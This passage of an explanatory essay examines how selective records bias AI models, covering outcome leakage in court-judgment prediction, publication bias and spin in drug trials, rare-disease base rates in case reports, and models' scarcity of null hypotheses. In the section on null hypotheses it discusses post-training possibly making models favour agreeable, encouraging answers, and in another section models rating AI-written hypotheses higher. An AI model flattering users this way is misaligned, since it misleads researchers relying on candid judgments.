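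Formalism is the wrong way to predict how judges will rule if they are not formalists. GPT-5's answers would have correctly predicted 52% of the 61 judges' rulings in the car accident case, while guessing Nebraska every time would have been right 69% of the time.

### Facts written after the result

Judges are selective in their accounts of the facts as well as in their reasons, and this can make a forecasting model look better than it is. Researchers in legal judgment prediction usually take the facts from a court's opinion and train a model to predict the result. But judges typically craft those facts with an outcome in mind, as Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Law and NLP*. An opinion may state that a worker "failed to establish" an allegation, which nobody could have known when the worker filed the claim. A model that relies on this outcome leakage will do worse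 on a new dispute that no judge has yet described.

*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) describes a review by Medvedeva and McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 (7%) did. Many of the others gave the model text from the final judgment, sometimes including the verdict. Accuracy was much lower in the few studies that made real predictions.

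Watson and colleagues measured the effect of leakage in their study of the UK Employment Tribunal. For each claim, language models extracted a short description and a summary of the facts from the judgment, and these served as the input. The prompt for the summaries was meant to exclude any statement of the result, but human reviewers still found signs of the outcome in about a quarter of the 1,128 test claims. Most of the models did better on those claims than on the rest.

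The researchers then examined one of their simpler models, which based its predictions on 5,000 three-word phrases. They used the language model DeepSeek to pick out phrases that might reveal the outcome, and it flagged 200, such as "claimant failed to". The scores below come from several experiments with these phrases. They are macro-F1 scores, from 0 to 100, which average accuracy over wins, losses and other outcomes, with each type counting equally.

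| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on all phrases | 62.27 |
| Trained on only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| Trained on all phrases, flagged ones masked in the test | 60.85 |
| Retrained and tested without the flagged phrases | 61.62 |
| Law PhD students with the same summaries | about 51 |

A model that used only 4% of the phrases did better than people with training in employment law. Its score is weak evidence of legal skill if the phrases reveal the answer. But removing them lowered the full model's score by less than one and a half points, and retraining recovered about half of that loss. Watson and colleagues conclude that published judgments contain useful information beyond the obvious giveaways, so researchers can still use them after checking for leakage.

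This conclusion depends on how well the 200 phrases capture the leakage, and the evidence for that is weak. When two legal experts independently checked a sample of 30 phrases, they agreed on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with one expert on 67% and with the other on 53%. Some flagged phrases may also be legitimate clues. "Unauthorised deduction from" helped the model predict wins, but it could just identify a claim about unpaid wages, which a worker would know about from the start.

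The retrained model may have relied on leakage that no list of phrases could remove. A judge who has decided to reject a claim may spend more words on the worker's absences than on the manager's conduct, and a summary of the judgment will tend to keep that balance. Masking "claimant failed to" does not change which facts the judge chose to include. The small loss after retraining could therefore mean either that the model had learned something useful about employment disputes or that it had found subtler signs of the result.

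It would be better to test models on documents written before the decision. Watson and colleagues cite an experiment by Medvedeva and colleagues (2021) on the European Court of Human Rights, in which a model performed worse when it used documents from before the judgment. Part of the drop may have occurred because early documents do not always contain everything the court later considered. For the UK tribunal, the obvious documents to use would be workers' claim forms and employers' response forms, but researchers mostly cannot get them. Until they can, Watson and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for cases with and without apparent leakage, checking which phrases most affect the predictions, and retraining without the suspicious ones.

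### Facts that assume guilt

In criminal cases, the slant usually favours the prosecution. A case reaches court only after investigators have found enough evidence to suspect someone, and the facts in a written judgment often follow the prosecution's account. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, argue that models trained on such descriptions learn to treat that account as neutral. The training data also contain far more convictions than acquittals, which further biases the models towards predicting guilt.

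One earlier remedy was to rewrite real cases so that the defendant became innocent, then train a model on the results. Jeong and Lee tested such a model on 3,412 real South Korean judgments, a new collection they built from acquittals. It wrongly predicted guilt for 82.93% of the innocent defendants. They think it had learned artificial signs of innocence that real judgments lack. The rewritten cases came from Chinese courts, so the change of country may also have contributed.

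Their own remedy needs no further training. One language model plays both a judge and a defence lawyer, and considers three questions in order: whether the act was a crime, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible for it. At each stage the judge gives an opinion, the lawyer looks for reasonable doubt, and the judge decides again. With Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, this reduced the rate of wrongly predicted guilt on the Korean cases to 16.69%. But the lawyer can argue only from the facts in the description, so any evidence the judgment left out is still missing.

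The method also misses more guilty defendants. On the rewritten Chinese cases, adding the lawyer cut the share of innocent defendants wrongly predicted guilty from 53.21% to 10.71%, but raised the share of guilty defendants wrongly predicted innocent from 3.93% to 33.93%. The average of the two error rates fell, so the model's judgment improved somewhat, but most of the change was a general shift towards acquittal.

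How good this trade-off is depends on how many defendants are guilty. If 950 of 1,000 are, then at those error rates adding the lawyer would save about 21 innocent people from a wrong prediction of guilt and let about 285 more guilty people go free. That is roughly 13 guilty people freed for each innocent person saved. The ratio is somewhat higher than in the old legal maxim, quoted by Jeong and Lee, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

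## Medical models, published trials and case reports

Medical models can learn from clinical trials, case reports and hospital records, and each source is selective in its own way. Journals tend to publish trials in which the treatment worked and case reports in which the diagnosis was rare or surprising. Hospital records cover far more ordinary patients, but a disease usually appears in them only if a doctor looked for it.

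### Trials in journals and in regulators' files

Publication bias is easier to measure in drug trials than in court decisions. To get a new drug approved in the United States, a company must report the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including unpublished ones. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the journal articles. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

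| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The FDA considered 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of the published ones looked positive. The odds of a positive result were about 1 to 1 in the FDA's files and 16 to 1 in the journals. The unpublished trials explain only part of this difference. If journals had described every published trial as the FDA did, 37 of 51, or 73%, would have looked positive. The rest of the difference comes from 11 trials that the FDA did not consider positive but whose articles made them look positive. The odds formula for selection does not account for these 11 trials, because it applies only when outcomes are recorded correctly.

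In an update with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals reported all of those accurately. Journals accurately reported seven of the other 15 (47%). For the older drugs, by the update's count, journals accurately reported four of the 37 trials that the FDA had not judged positive (11%).

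Six of the remaining trials never appeared in a journal. The last two appeared only in a joint article, which pooled their data and used a different method to account for patients who dropped out. The pooled result was statistically significant, although neither trial's own result was. If those two count as positive, 17 of the 24 published trials (71%) looked positive.

The drugs also looked less effective in the FDA's files than in journals. The table gives the average difference between drug and placebo, measured in standard deviations.

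| | FDA files | Journals | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 older drugs | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 4 newer drugs | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

Two of the newer drugs, vilazodone and desvenlafaxine, account for the remaining inflation. Five of vilazodone's seven trials were negative, and none of the five appeared in a journal. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the inflation fell to about zero. But the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, so the narrower analysis leaves out many of the failures.

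Bias in newly published trials may therefore be shrinking, but a model's training text also includes decades of older articles. That text may include material that corrects them, such as Turner's paper and the reviews the FDA posts online.

### Do models expect treatments to work?

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) argues that language models inherit the optimism of the scientific literature, but has no measurements to support this. Lee proposes a test in which models see the designs of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, without the results, and estimate each one's chance of success. If Lee is right, the models will overestimate the chances of the trials that failed.

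The closest existing test found that models were instead too pessimistic. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four recent models how likely each of 675 late-stage cancer trials was to run to completion. Of these trials, 75.4% did, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 66% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 71% for GPT-5.5. The models also recalled too many trials as stopped. Depending on the model, between 30% and 53% of those trials had actually finished.

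However, a completed trial can still find that the drug does not work, and most of the stopped trials had not clearly failed. Of the 434 in Fezzi's wider sample, 15.7% were reported as stopped for poor efficacy and 28.1% for trouble recruiting patients. The sample also leaves out trials whose sponsors never posted results in the public registry.

The forecasts may not show how the models would judge an unfamiliar trial, because the models could identify many of these from the design alone, giving the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of them. The registry also leaks information about outcomes, since for a stopped trial it lists the number of patients who had joined by the time it stopped, typically about half the planned number. The models were given that figure but not the planned one.

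A more direct test would be to ask models how large each drug's benefit is. Among the older antidepressants, the inflation in journals ranged from 0.03 for one form of paroxetine to 0.22 for mirtazapine. If a model overestimated each drug's benefit in proportion to this inflation, selective publication would be the likely cause. Lee suggests a similar comparison across medical fields. Nobody appears to have done either, so it is unknown whether missing trials cause models to overstate the benefits of drugs.

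### Spin

Researchers have better evidence on how models react to misleading articles. An article can mislead through spin, which is wording that makes a treatment sound better than the results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found spin in about 60% of abstracts for trials whose main result was not statistically significant.

They gave 22 models the abstracts of 30 such cancer trials, all containing spin, and versions that earlier researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. One original concludes that a breast cancer treatment was "at least as effective" as the alternative, while the neutral version says it was "not more effective". Both versions hide the treatments' names. The models rated from 0 to 10 how likely each treatment was to benefit patients.

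In the earlier study, spin raised cancer experts' ratings by an average of 0.71 points, and it raised all 22 models' ratings by more. Yun and colleagues then had the models write plain-language summaries of the abstracts, and asked three models to rate the treatments from the summaries alone. Spin in the original abstract raised these ratings by 2.5 to 4.3 points, depending on which model did the rating. Ratings from patients would be better evidence, since the three models were themselves susceptible to spin.

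Many models could recognise spin when asked to look for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the abstracts, and the average across all models was 67%, where guessing would give 50%. But even the models best at detecting spin were more swayed by it than the experts were. Yun and colleagues report that some prompts, such as one that tells the model whether an abstract contains spin, can reduce the effect.

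The neutral versions differ from the originals in content as well as tone. The neutral version for the breast cancer trial, for example, adds the number of deaths in each group, which could give a model good reason to change its rating. But the same changes affected the experts' ratings less. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

This experiment is most relevant to tools that retrieve and summarise research. Its abstracts hide the treatments' names, so it cannot show whether spin in the training text has led a model to overrate a particular drug. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) describes a related benchmark, which tests whether models discount studies at high risk of bias as expert reviewers do. Like the experiment, it uses studies that someone has already found, so it does not test whether a model allows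 for missing ones.

### Why journals print rare diagnoses

A case report describes one patient or a few, and doctors would learn little from another report of ordinary pneumonia. Journals therefore favour rare diseases, unusual forms of common diseases and conditions that are easy to mistake for something else. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, for instance, regularly prints case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes them as generally diagnostic puzzles that end in a definite answer confirmed by a pathologist.

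Some developers deliberately train on case reports. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) takes its training cases from a collection of 36,131 case-report articles on 1,727 rare diseases. This is a sensible way to teach a model what a rare disease looks like, but a model cannot learn from these reports how often a patient with the same symptoms has a common disease instead.

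Anxiety can cause repeated attacks of headache, sweating and a racing heart, and so can a phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour of the adrenal gland. In this invented example, 10% of people with anxiety and 60% of people with the tumour have these attacks. The table shows 10,000 patients from a clinic and 10,000 from journals, each with one of the two conditions.

| | Anxiety | Tumour | Anxiety with attacks | Tumour with attacks | Chance of tumour, given attacks |
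|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 9,980 | 20 | 998 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Journals | 2,000 | 8,000 | 200 | 4,800 | 96% |

By Bayes' rule, learning about the attacks multiplies the odds of the tumour by the likelihood ratio, which is 60% divided by 10%, or 6. In the clinic, the odds rise from about 1:500 to 6:500. In the journals, they rise from 4:1 to 24:1. A model trained on the journals would overestimate the odds of a tumour by a factor of about 2,000, even if it had learned the symptom rates for both conditions exactly.

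Giving the model the clinic's frequencies would correct this error, but only if symptoms were as common in published cases as in other patients with the same disease. Journals might prefer tumour cases without the typical attacks, since those are harder to diagnose. If only 30% of the tumour patients in journals had attacks, the model would learn a likelihood ratio of 3. Even with the right frequencies, it would then put the chance of a tumour at 0.6% for a patient with attacks, half the true figure. Case reports can therefore make a disease look too common and its typical symptoms less informative than they are.

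### Do models overdiagnose rare diseases?

Models overestimate the probability of some diseases, though not necessarily rare ones. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* compared a language model with 553 clinicians on five written cases. In one case, the chance of pneumonia before any test was between 25% and 42%. The model's median estimate was 72%, and the clinicians' was 80%. Clinicians see ordinary patients and still made the same mistake, so the model's error doesn't necessarily come from reading about unusual patients.

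Most tests on rare diseases find that models miss them. According to *MoBayes* (2026), GPT-5.4 did much worse on the rarest third of 49 diseases than on the others. The paper attributes this to the training text, in which common diseases appear more often, so the model gives them too much probability. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* found that four Chinese models had a similar gap between a common lung disease and a rare condition.

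This can be true even if journals overrepresent rare diseases. The collection of case reports above has about 21 articles per disease. That may be a lot relative to the number of patients but very little compared with what a model is trained on about asthma, which also appears in textbooks, news stories and patient leaflets.

Models seem to interpret medical abbreviations more accurately when those abbreviations appear more often with their meanings in training text. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) compared this frequency with models' accuracy and found correlations from 0.56 to 0.72. An abbreviation's frequency in the training text did not always match its frequency in real hospital notes.

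*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, which used 2,000 patient records. The researchers gave models a list of each patient's symptoms and other findings and asked for the five most likely diseases. For diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, eight small open models put the right diagnosis first in at most 4.6% of cases, compared with about 40% for less rare diseases. Much larger DeepSeek models put it first in 15.8% to 22.4% of cases in the rarest group. The gap remained when the researchers compared rarer and less rare diseases that appear equally often in text, but they had too few pairs to rule out scarce training text as the cause.

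Low scores on rare diseases do not prove that a model has the wrong base rates. Every patient in this benchmark had a confirmed diagnosis from a catalogue of genetic disorders, so a model whose base rates matched an ordinary clinic would do badly. In the adrenal example, anxiety is the best first guess for a clinic patient with attacks, but a model that always answered "anxiety" would miss every tumour. *MIMIC-RD* (2026), a test on the notes of 145 hospital patients, has the same ambiguity. When models missed a rare disease, they usually had the relevant information but ranked other conditions higher.

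A model's diagnoses also depend on how the user describes the situation. In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) gave 322 published quiz cases for radiologists to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked for three possible diagnoses for each. They changed only the introduction to each case.

| What the prompt said | Correct diagnosis among the three |
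|---|---|
| Nothing about the setting | 64.9% |
| This is a quiz, so rare diseases and unusual cases are more likely | 70.2% |
| You are a primary care doctor with a patient in your clinic | 59.9% |

In one case, the model changed its first answer from pelvic inflammatory disease to actinomycosis, a much rarer infection and the correct diagnosis, when told that the case came from a quiz. Its lower score in the clinic version is not necessarily a fault, because a model that favors common diseases should do worse on a quiz full of rare ones. The experiment shows that the model adjusts in the right direction, but not whether the probabilities it gives diseases in a clinic match their real frequencies.

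Both kinds of mistake harm patients. Wrongly suspecting a rare disease can lead to unnecessary tests and worry. But *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* reports that people with a rare disease already wait an average of four to eight years for a diagnosis, and making models more reluctant to name rare diseases could lengthen that wait.

### Microsoft's test on published puzzles

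*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, turned 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a diagnostic exercise. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system being evaluated asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A separate model with the full case file supplies the answers. If the published case does not mention a test, this model invents a plausible result.

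Microsoft's system has one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading theory and one who watches costs.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| Microsoft's system, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| 21 general doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |

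These results are good evidence that the system can start from a brief description and reach a difficult diagnosis. Memorization is unlikely to explain them, since the system did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The comparison with doctors is less informative, because the doctors attempted only those 56 cases, could not look anything up, and were all generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist.

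The test cannot show how the system would do in an ordinary clinic. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. In the adrenal example, a system that diagnosed the tumour in everyone with attacks would be right for 96% of the journal patients and 1.2% of the clinic patients. The costs may also differ in a clinic, because many people who visit one need no tests.

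Hospital records allow tests on a more ordinary mix of patients. *SUP-MIMIC* (2026) includes healthy cases as well as diseased ones, and nearly all the models it tested were much better at recognising the healthy ones. They missed diseases more often than they diagnosed diseases that weren't there, which is evidence against a general tendency to overdiagnose. But people in hospital records are not typical of those who visit a family doctor. A better test would follow every patient who came to a clinic with a common complaint until the cause was clear, and count both missed diseases and false alarms.

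### When a diagnosis depends on a test

Hospital records also have a version of the selective labels problem. Confirming some diagnoses requires a particular test, and doctors order it only for patients they already suspect of having the disease, so the records have no result for anyone else.

Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department with nausea and fatigue but no chest pain, and 50 of them are having a heart attack.

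| | Patients | Heart attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Not tested | 900 | 30 | 3.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

A model trained only on the tested patients would learn a risk of 20%, four times the true figure. A developer might instead include everyone and count the untested patients as healthy, because their records contain no diagnosis. The model would then learn a risk of 2%, less than half the true figure. As with published appeals, testing the model on more records of the same kind would not reveal either error.

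Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied this problem with real heart attack data. They built an algorithm to predict each patient's risk and looked for cases where the doctor's decision about testing did not match the predicted risk. A mismatch alone does not show that the doctor was wrong, since the doctor may have noticed something missing from the record. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore checked what happened to the patients afterwards.

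They found that doctors made mistakes in both directions, testing some patients whose risk was predictably low and who did not benefit, and failing to test some high-risk patients, who went on to have serious health problems or die. Later outcomes are useful because some, especially deaths, are recorded whether or not anyone ordered a test. But they are an imperfect substitute for test results, since patients die of other causes and a mild heart attack may leave no later trace.

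Long waits for a diagnosis create a similar gap for rare diseases. Someone three years into a six-year search for the cause of their symptoms appears in hospital records with a different diagnosis or none. If a benchmark treats the record as correct, a model that suspects the rare disease is marked wrong. Hospital records therefore probably understate how common rare diseases are, while case reports overstate it. Training on both will not reliably cancel the errors, because the number of articles about a disease does not depend on how many cases doctors have missed.

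## Scientific models and the missing null results

Drug regulators see every trial a company runs for approval, but most sciences have no comparable record, so unpublished experiments are hard to count. One exception is Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a US programme that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. In *Publication bias in the social sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) traced what happened to 221 TESS studies. According to BITSS's *New Study Sheds Light on File Drawer Problem*, they found working papers for the unpublished studies or asked the researchers about them.

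Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to reach publication, and researchers were 60 points more likely to write them up. EASE's *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), a summary for science editors, puts the publication rate at 20% for null results and about 60% for the comparison group. Lee adds that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results. Together these figures give an approximate breakdown:

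| Out of 100 studies | Published | Written up but not published | Never written up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong results | 60 | 33 | 7 |
| Null results | 20 | 13 | 67 |

Once researchers had written up a study, its result made little difference to whether it was published. About 61% of the write-ups of null results were published, compared with 65% for strong results. Most of the missing null results were therefore lost before an editor could reject them, although researchers may have given up because they expected a rejection. Poor quality is unlikely to explain the loss, since every proposal had passed the same review.

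For a registered report, a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. Lee cites a study by Scheel and colleagues (2021), in which 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers had positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. Missing studies probably explain only part of the difference. In ordinary papers, researchers can also try several analyses until one gives a positive result, and they may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt.

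### How often models propose a null hypothesis

A model trained on this literature might learn to favor ideas that predict an effect. Bao, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), using 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each preprint, a language model extracted the authors' hypotheses, their research question and some factual background. The researchers then gave only the question and background to 26 models, and asked each for as many hypotheses as the authors had stated.

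They counted a hypothesis as null only if a study's researchers actually predicted no effect. They excluded the routine statement that "there is no difference between the groups", which researchers make in order to reject it. In one example, researchers predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not alter their dislike of the opposing party. GPT-4o predicted that more content from the other side would reduce the dislike. OpenAI's o3 predicted a reduction among weak partisans and an increase among strong ones.

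Authors proposed a null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. The table shows some rates from a further check on 10,000 papers.

| | Papers with a null hypothesis, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Human authors | 103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 2 |
| o1 | 1 |

None of the models proposed a null in 90.6% of the cases where the authors did. Giving the models the paper's whole introduction made no consistent difference, and a system that could search the web did no better. The gap also appeared with journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint, which the models are very unlikely to have seen in training.

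A general lack of variety does not explain the shortage. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced hypotheses about as diverse as the authors' own, yet two of them, o1 and o3-mini, had some of the lowest null rates.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Authors often know their results by the time they write a preprint, and some will have had early data suggesting a null result that no model could have had. The prompt also asked for "publishable" hypotheses. A model that had correctly learned how rarely null results are published could reasonably leave them out, even if it rated a null as likely. Authors also want to publish, so the word "publishable" may not explain the whole gap. Running the models again without it would show how much it matters.

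### Training data or post-training?

Bao and colleagues consider two main explanations. The pretraining data may have contained too few null hypotheses, because scientists seldom publish them. Or post-training may be responsible, because people who compare answers tend to prefer agreeable ones, and "this will probably have no effect" is discouraging to someone with a research question.

If post-training were the main cause, a base model, which has been through pretraining only, should propose many more nulls than the finished version. Bao and colleagues compared three pairs of small models:

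| Model | Change in null hypotheses after post-training |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3B | 91.0% fewer |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1% fewer |
| OLMo-3-7B | 3% more |

They conclude that there is no consistent pattern and that the training data remain a possible explanation. This is fair, but the results do not rule out post-training as a cause. In two of the three pairs, post-training removed most of the null hypotheses. Ministral's fell by 91%, so its base version had proposed about eleven times as many. If the finished version proposed nulls for 0.1% of papers, the base version would have roughly matched human authors, and its pretraining text could hardly be the cause. The comparison gives only relative changes, so it does not show whether the base models proposed fewer nulls than human authors.

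The OLMo result suggests the opposite, because post-training did not reduce that model's null hypotheses at all. Most likely, the cause differs between models. Three pairs are too few to tell which cause is more common, and none involved a large model.

Bao and colleagues also suggest that null hypotheses are harder to think of. "A has no effect on B" is interesting only if people expected an effect, so whoever proposes it has to know what the field expects. Much of the knowledge about what does not work stays in notebooks and conversations that no model can access.

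### Models as judges of hypotheses

In the same study, Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists to rate the models' ideas. Each received five AI-generated hypotheses based on their own paper. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. In each set, a scientist scored one hypothesis from 1 to 9 on its novelty, its feasibility, its probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it.

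Three models then rated the hypotheses under the same instructions. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure. That sounds poor, but scientists disagree with one another too. In reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, Bao and colleagues found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, two raters with correlation ρ put a pair in the same order with probability

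1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

so 61% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. Reviewing a whole paper is a different task from rating a one-sentence hypothesis, but the best model judges may not have been much further from the scientists than scientists are from each other.

The models' use of the rating scale is stronger evidence of a problem. Their scores bunched in the upper middle, while the scientists gave weak ideas low marks. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. The models also favoured AI-generated hypotheses. For novelty, DeepSeek-R1 gave these an average of 7.30 and the scientists' own 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave averages of 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists did not rate their own hypotheses, so nothing in the study supports the higher novelty scores for the AI ones.

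Lee argues that a model reviewer trained on published successes may not recognize failure, which would explain generous scores. Post-training towards agreeable answers would explain the scores equally well, and the study did not compare judges before and after post-training.

#### A reward model trained on scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues also trained a judge of their own. They took Qwen3-14B, an open model, and gave it pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. For each pair, training lowers the loss

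−log σ(Δ − λm)

where Δ is the model's score for the hypothesis the scientist preferred minus its score for the other, m is the difference between the scientist's two ratings, λ sets how much that difference counts, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the model scores the preferred idea one point higher. With λ = 0 the loss is 0.31. With λ = 1 and a three-point difference in the scientist's ratings, it is 2.13, so training pushes the two scores further apart.

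The table shows how often each judge agreed with the scientist about new pairs.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reward model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| New reward model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, comparing pairs directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |

The new model clearly beats the existing reward model, which does little better than chance. Its lead over Deep Research is smaller, but general models' answers changed when the researchers reworded the question or swapped the order of the ideas.

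Training on ratings avoids one bias of the published record, because scientists rated bad ideas as well as good ones, but they could rate only what the models had proposed. Nearly every model proposed a null hypothesis for fewer than 0.4% of the 25,139 papers (about 100), so the reward model's training data probably included very few. This is another case of the selective labels problem, because the reward model has almost no evidence of what scientists think of a good null hypothesis. It might score one badly just because it is unfamiliar.

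Scientists also tend to prefer safe ideas. Their willingness to pursue a hypothesis rose by 0.31 points for each extra point of probability, but by only 0.12 for each extra point of novelty. A system that proposed whatever scientists most wanted to pursue would therefore tend to suggest ideas they already believed.

### Chauhan's null result gap

Some AI systems now run much of the research process, from searching the literature and proposing hypotheses to running experiments and reviewing the resulting papers. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that such systems could amplify publication bias, and offers two formulas to measure the danger. One is the null result gap:

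Δ = P(presented as positive | published) − P(true or replicates | published)

Chauhan assumes that 92% of published hypotheses in psychology appear as successes. A project that repeated 100 psychology studies replicated about 36% of them, so the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 92% is plausible, since Scheel and colleagues found 96% in ordinary psychology papers, and Fanelli's survey of many disciplines, which Lee cites, found a peak of 88.6% in 2005.

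Both probabilities in the gap refer only to published hypotheses, so unpublished studies affect neither. The gap therefore does not measure how many null results are missing, despite its name. For example, a field might test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and publish only positive results.

| | Published | True, among published | Null results hidden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies detect 50% of true effects, with 5% false positives | 95 | 53% | 905 | 0.47 |
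| Studies detect 90% of true effects, with 5% false positives | 135 | 67% | 865 | 0.33 |
| Studies detect 50% of true effects, with no false positives | 50 | 100% | 950 | 0 |

The last field leaves the most null results unpublished, yet it has no gap. Better studies shrink the gap even when the rule for publication stays the same. The gap is still a useful measure of how far to trust a published claim, but it reflects both selective publication and weak studies. Publishing every null result would not fix the weak studies.

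#### The amplification index

Chauhan's other formula is meant to show how an automated system makes the gap worse. It multiplies three numbers, one each for retrieving papers, writing about them and evaluating the result:

A = 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

Chauhan then uses the same symbol for a product that includes the gap, 0.56 × 2.18 ≈ 1.22. This figure cannot be the size of the gap after amplification, because a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. Chauhan acknowledges this and describes the figure as a sign that the system has reached a "saturated regime".

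Working with odds avoids the difficulty. If 92% of published hypotheses look successful, the odds are 11.5 to 1. A pipeline that multiplied those odds by 2.18 would raise them to about 25 to 1, or 96%, and the gap would grow from 0.56 to 0.60. On this reading, amplification adds little in a field where nearly every hypothesis already looks successful. It would matter more in a field with mixed results, since the same factor would raise an apparent success rate of 50% to 69%.

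The three multipliers are assumptions, which Chauhan calls first-order estimates. The 1.4 for retrieval rests partly on the 40-point difference that Franco and colleagues found, but that difference arises before publication, so it has already shaped the literature the system searches. A better reason for the multiplier is that authors often leave negative findings out of titles and abstracts, where search tools look. The 1.3 for writing draws on evidence that language models overgeneralise in summaries, but overgeneralising need not favour positive results. The 1.2 for evaluation draws partly on models' preference for whichever answer comes first, but that preference would help a null result if it came first.

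Chauhan points out that more cautious multipliers still give amplification, with 1.1 at every stage producing 1.33. But the index's definition does not allow multipliers below 1, so the index can never show a pipeline correcting the bias. A system that deliberately searched for failed replications might correct it.

Researchers could measure the multipliers by running such a system on questions where they know every study, including unpublished ones. They could then compare the odds of positive to null evidence in the full set, in the papers the system retrieves, in its summary and in the ideas it keeps.

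The basic worry does not depend on the index. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. Many early papers supported it, but a large study across several laboratories later found little sign of the effect. A system that retrieved only the early papers could propose new experiments on a theory that had already failed its best test.

#### Is the literature already changing?

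Chauhan also warns of a loop in which papers written with AI enter the literature and later models learn from them. Bao and colleagues looked for early signs of this in 38.9 million medical and social science papers from 2010 to 2025. They measured the share of abstracts that contained no null prediction or finding. That share had been falling, perhaps because of reforms such as registering studies in advance, but it rose after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The rise was larger in medicine, where more papers involve AI.

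This timing is consistent with the loop but does not establish it, because the analysis does not identify which authors used a language model. AI could also have led researchers to use large datasets, in which null results are rarer. Simple editing is an unlikely cause, because the rate of null statements did not change when Bao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019.

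### Predicting experiments outside the record

The best evidence suggests that missing null results have not badly distorted what models know. If they had, models should do poorly on experiments absent from their training data, and they don't seem to. Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

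Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate the answers of many different Americans under each condition of an experiment, then took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect, so GPT-4 did not have to state what the experiment would find. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the end of GPT-4's training data. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported an overall correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects.

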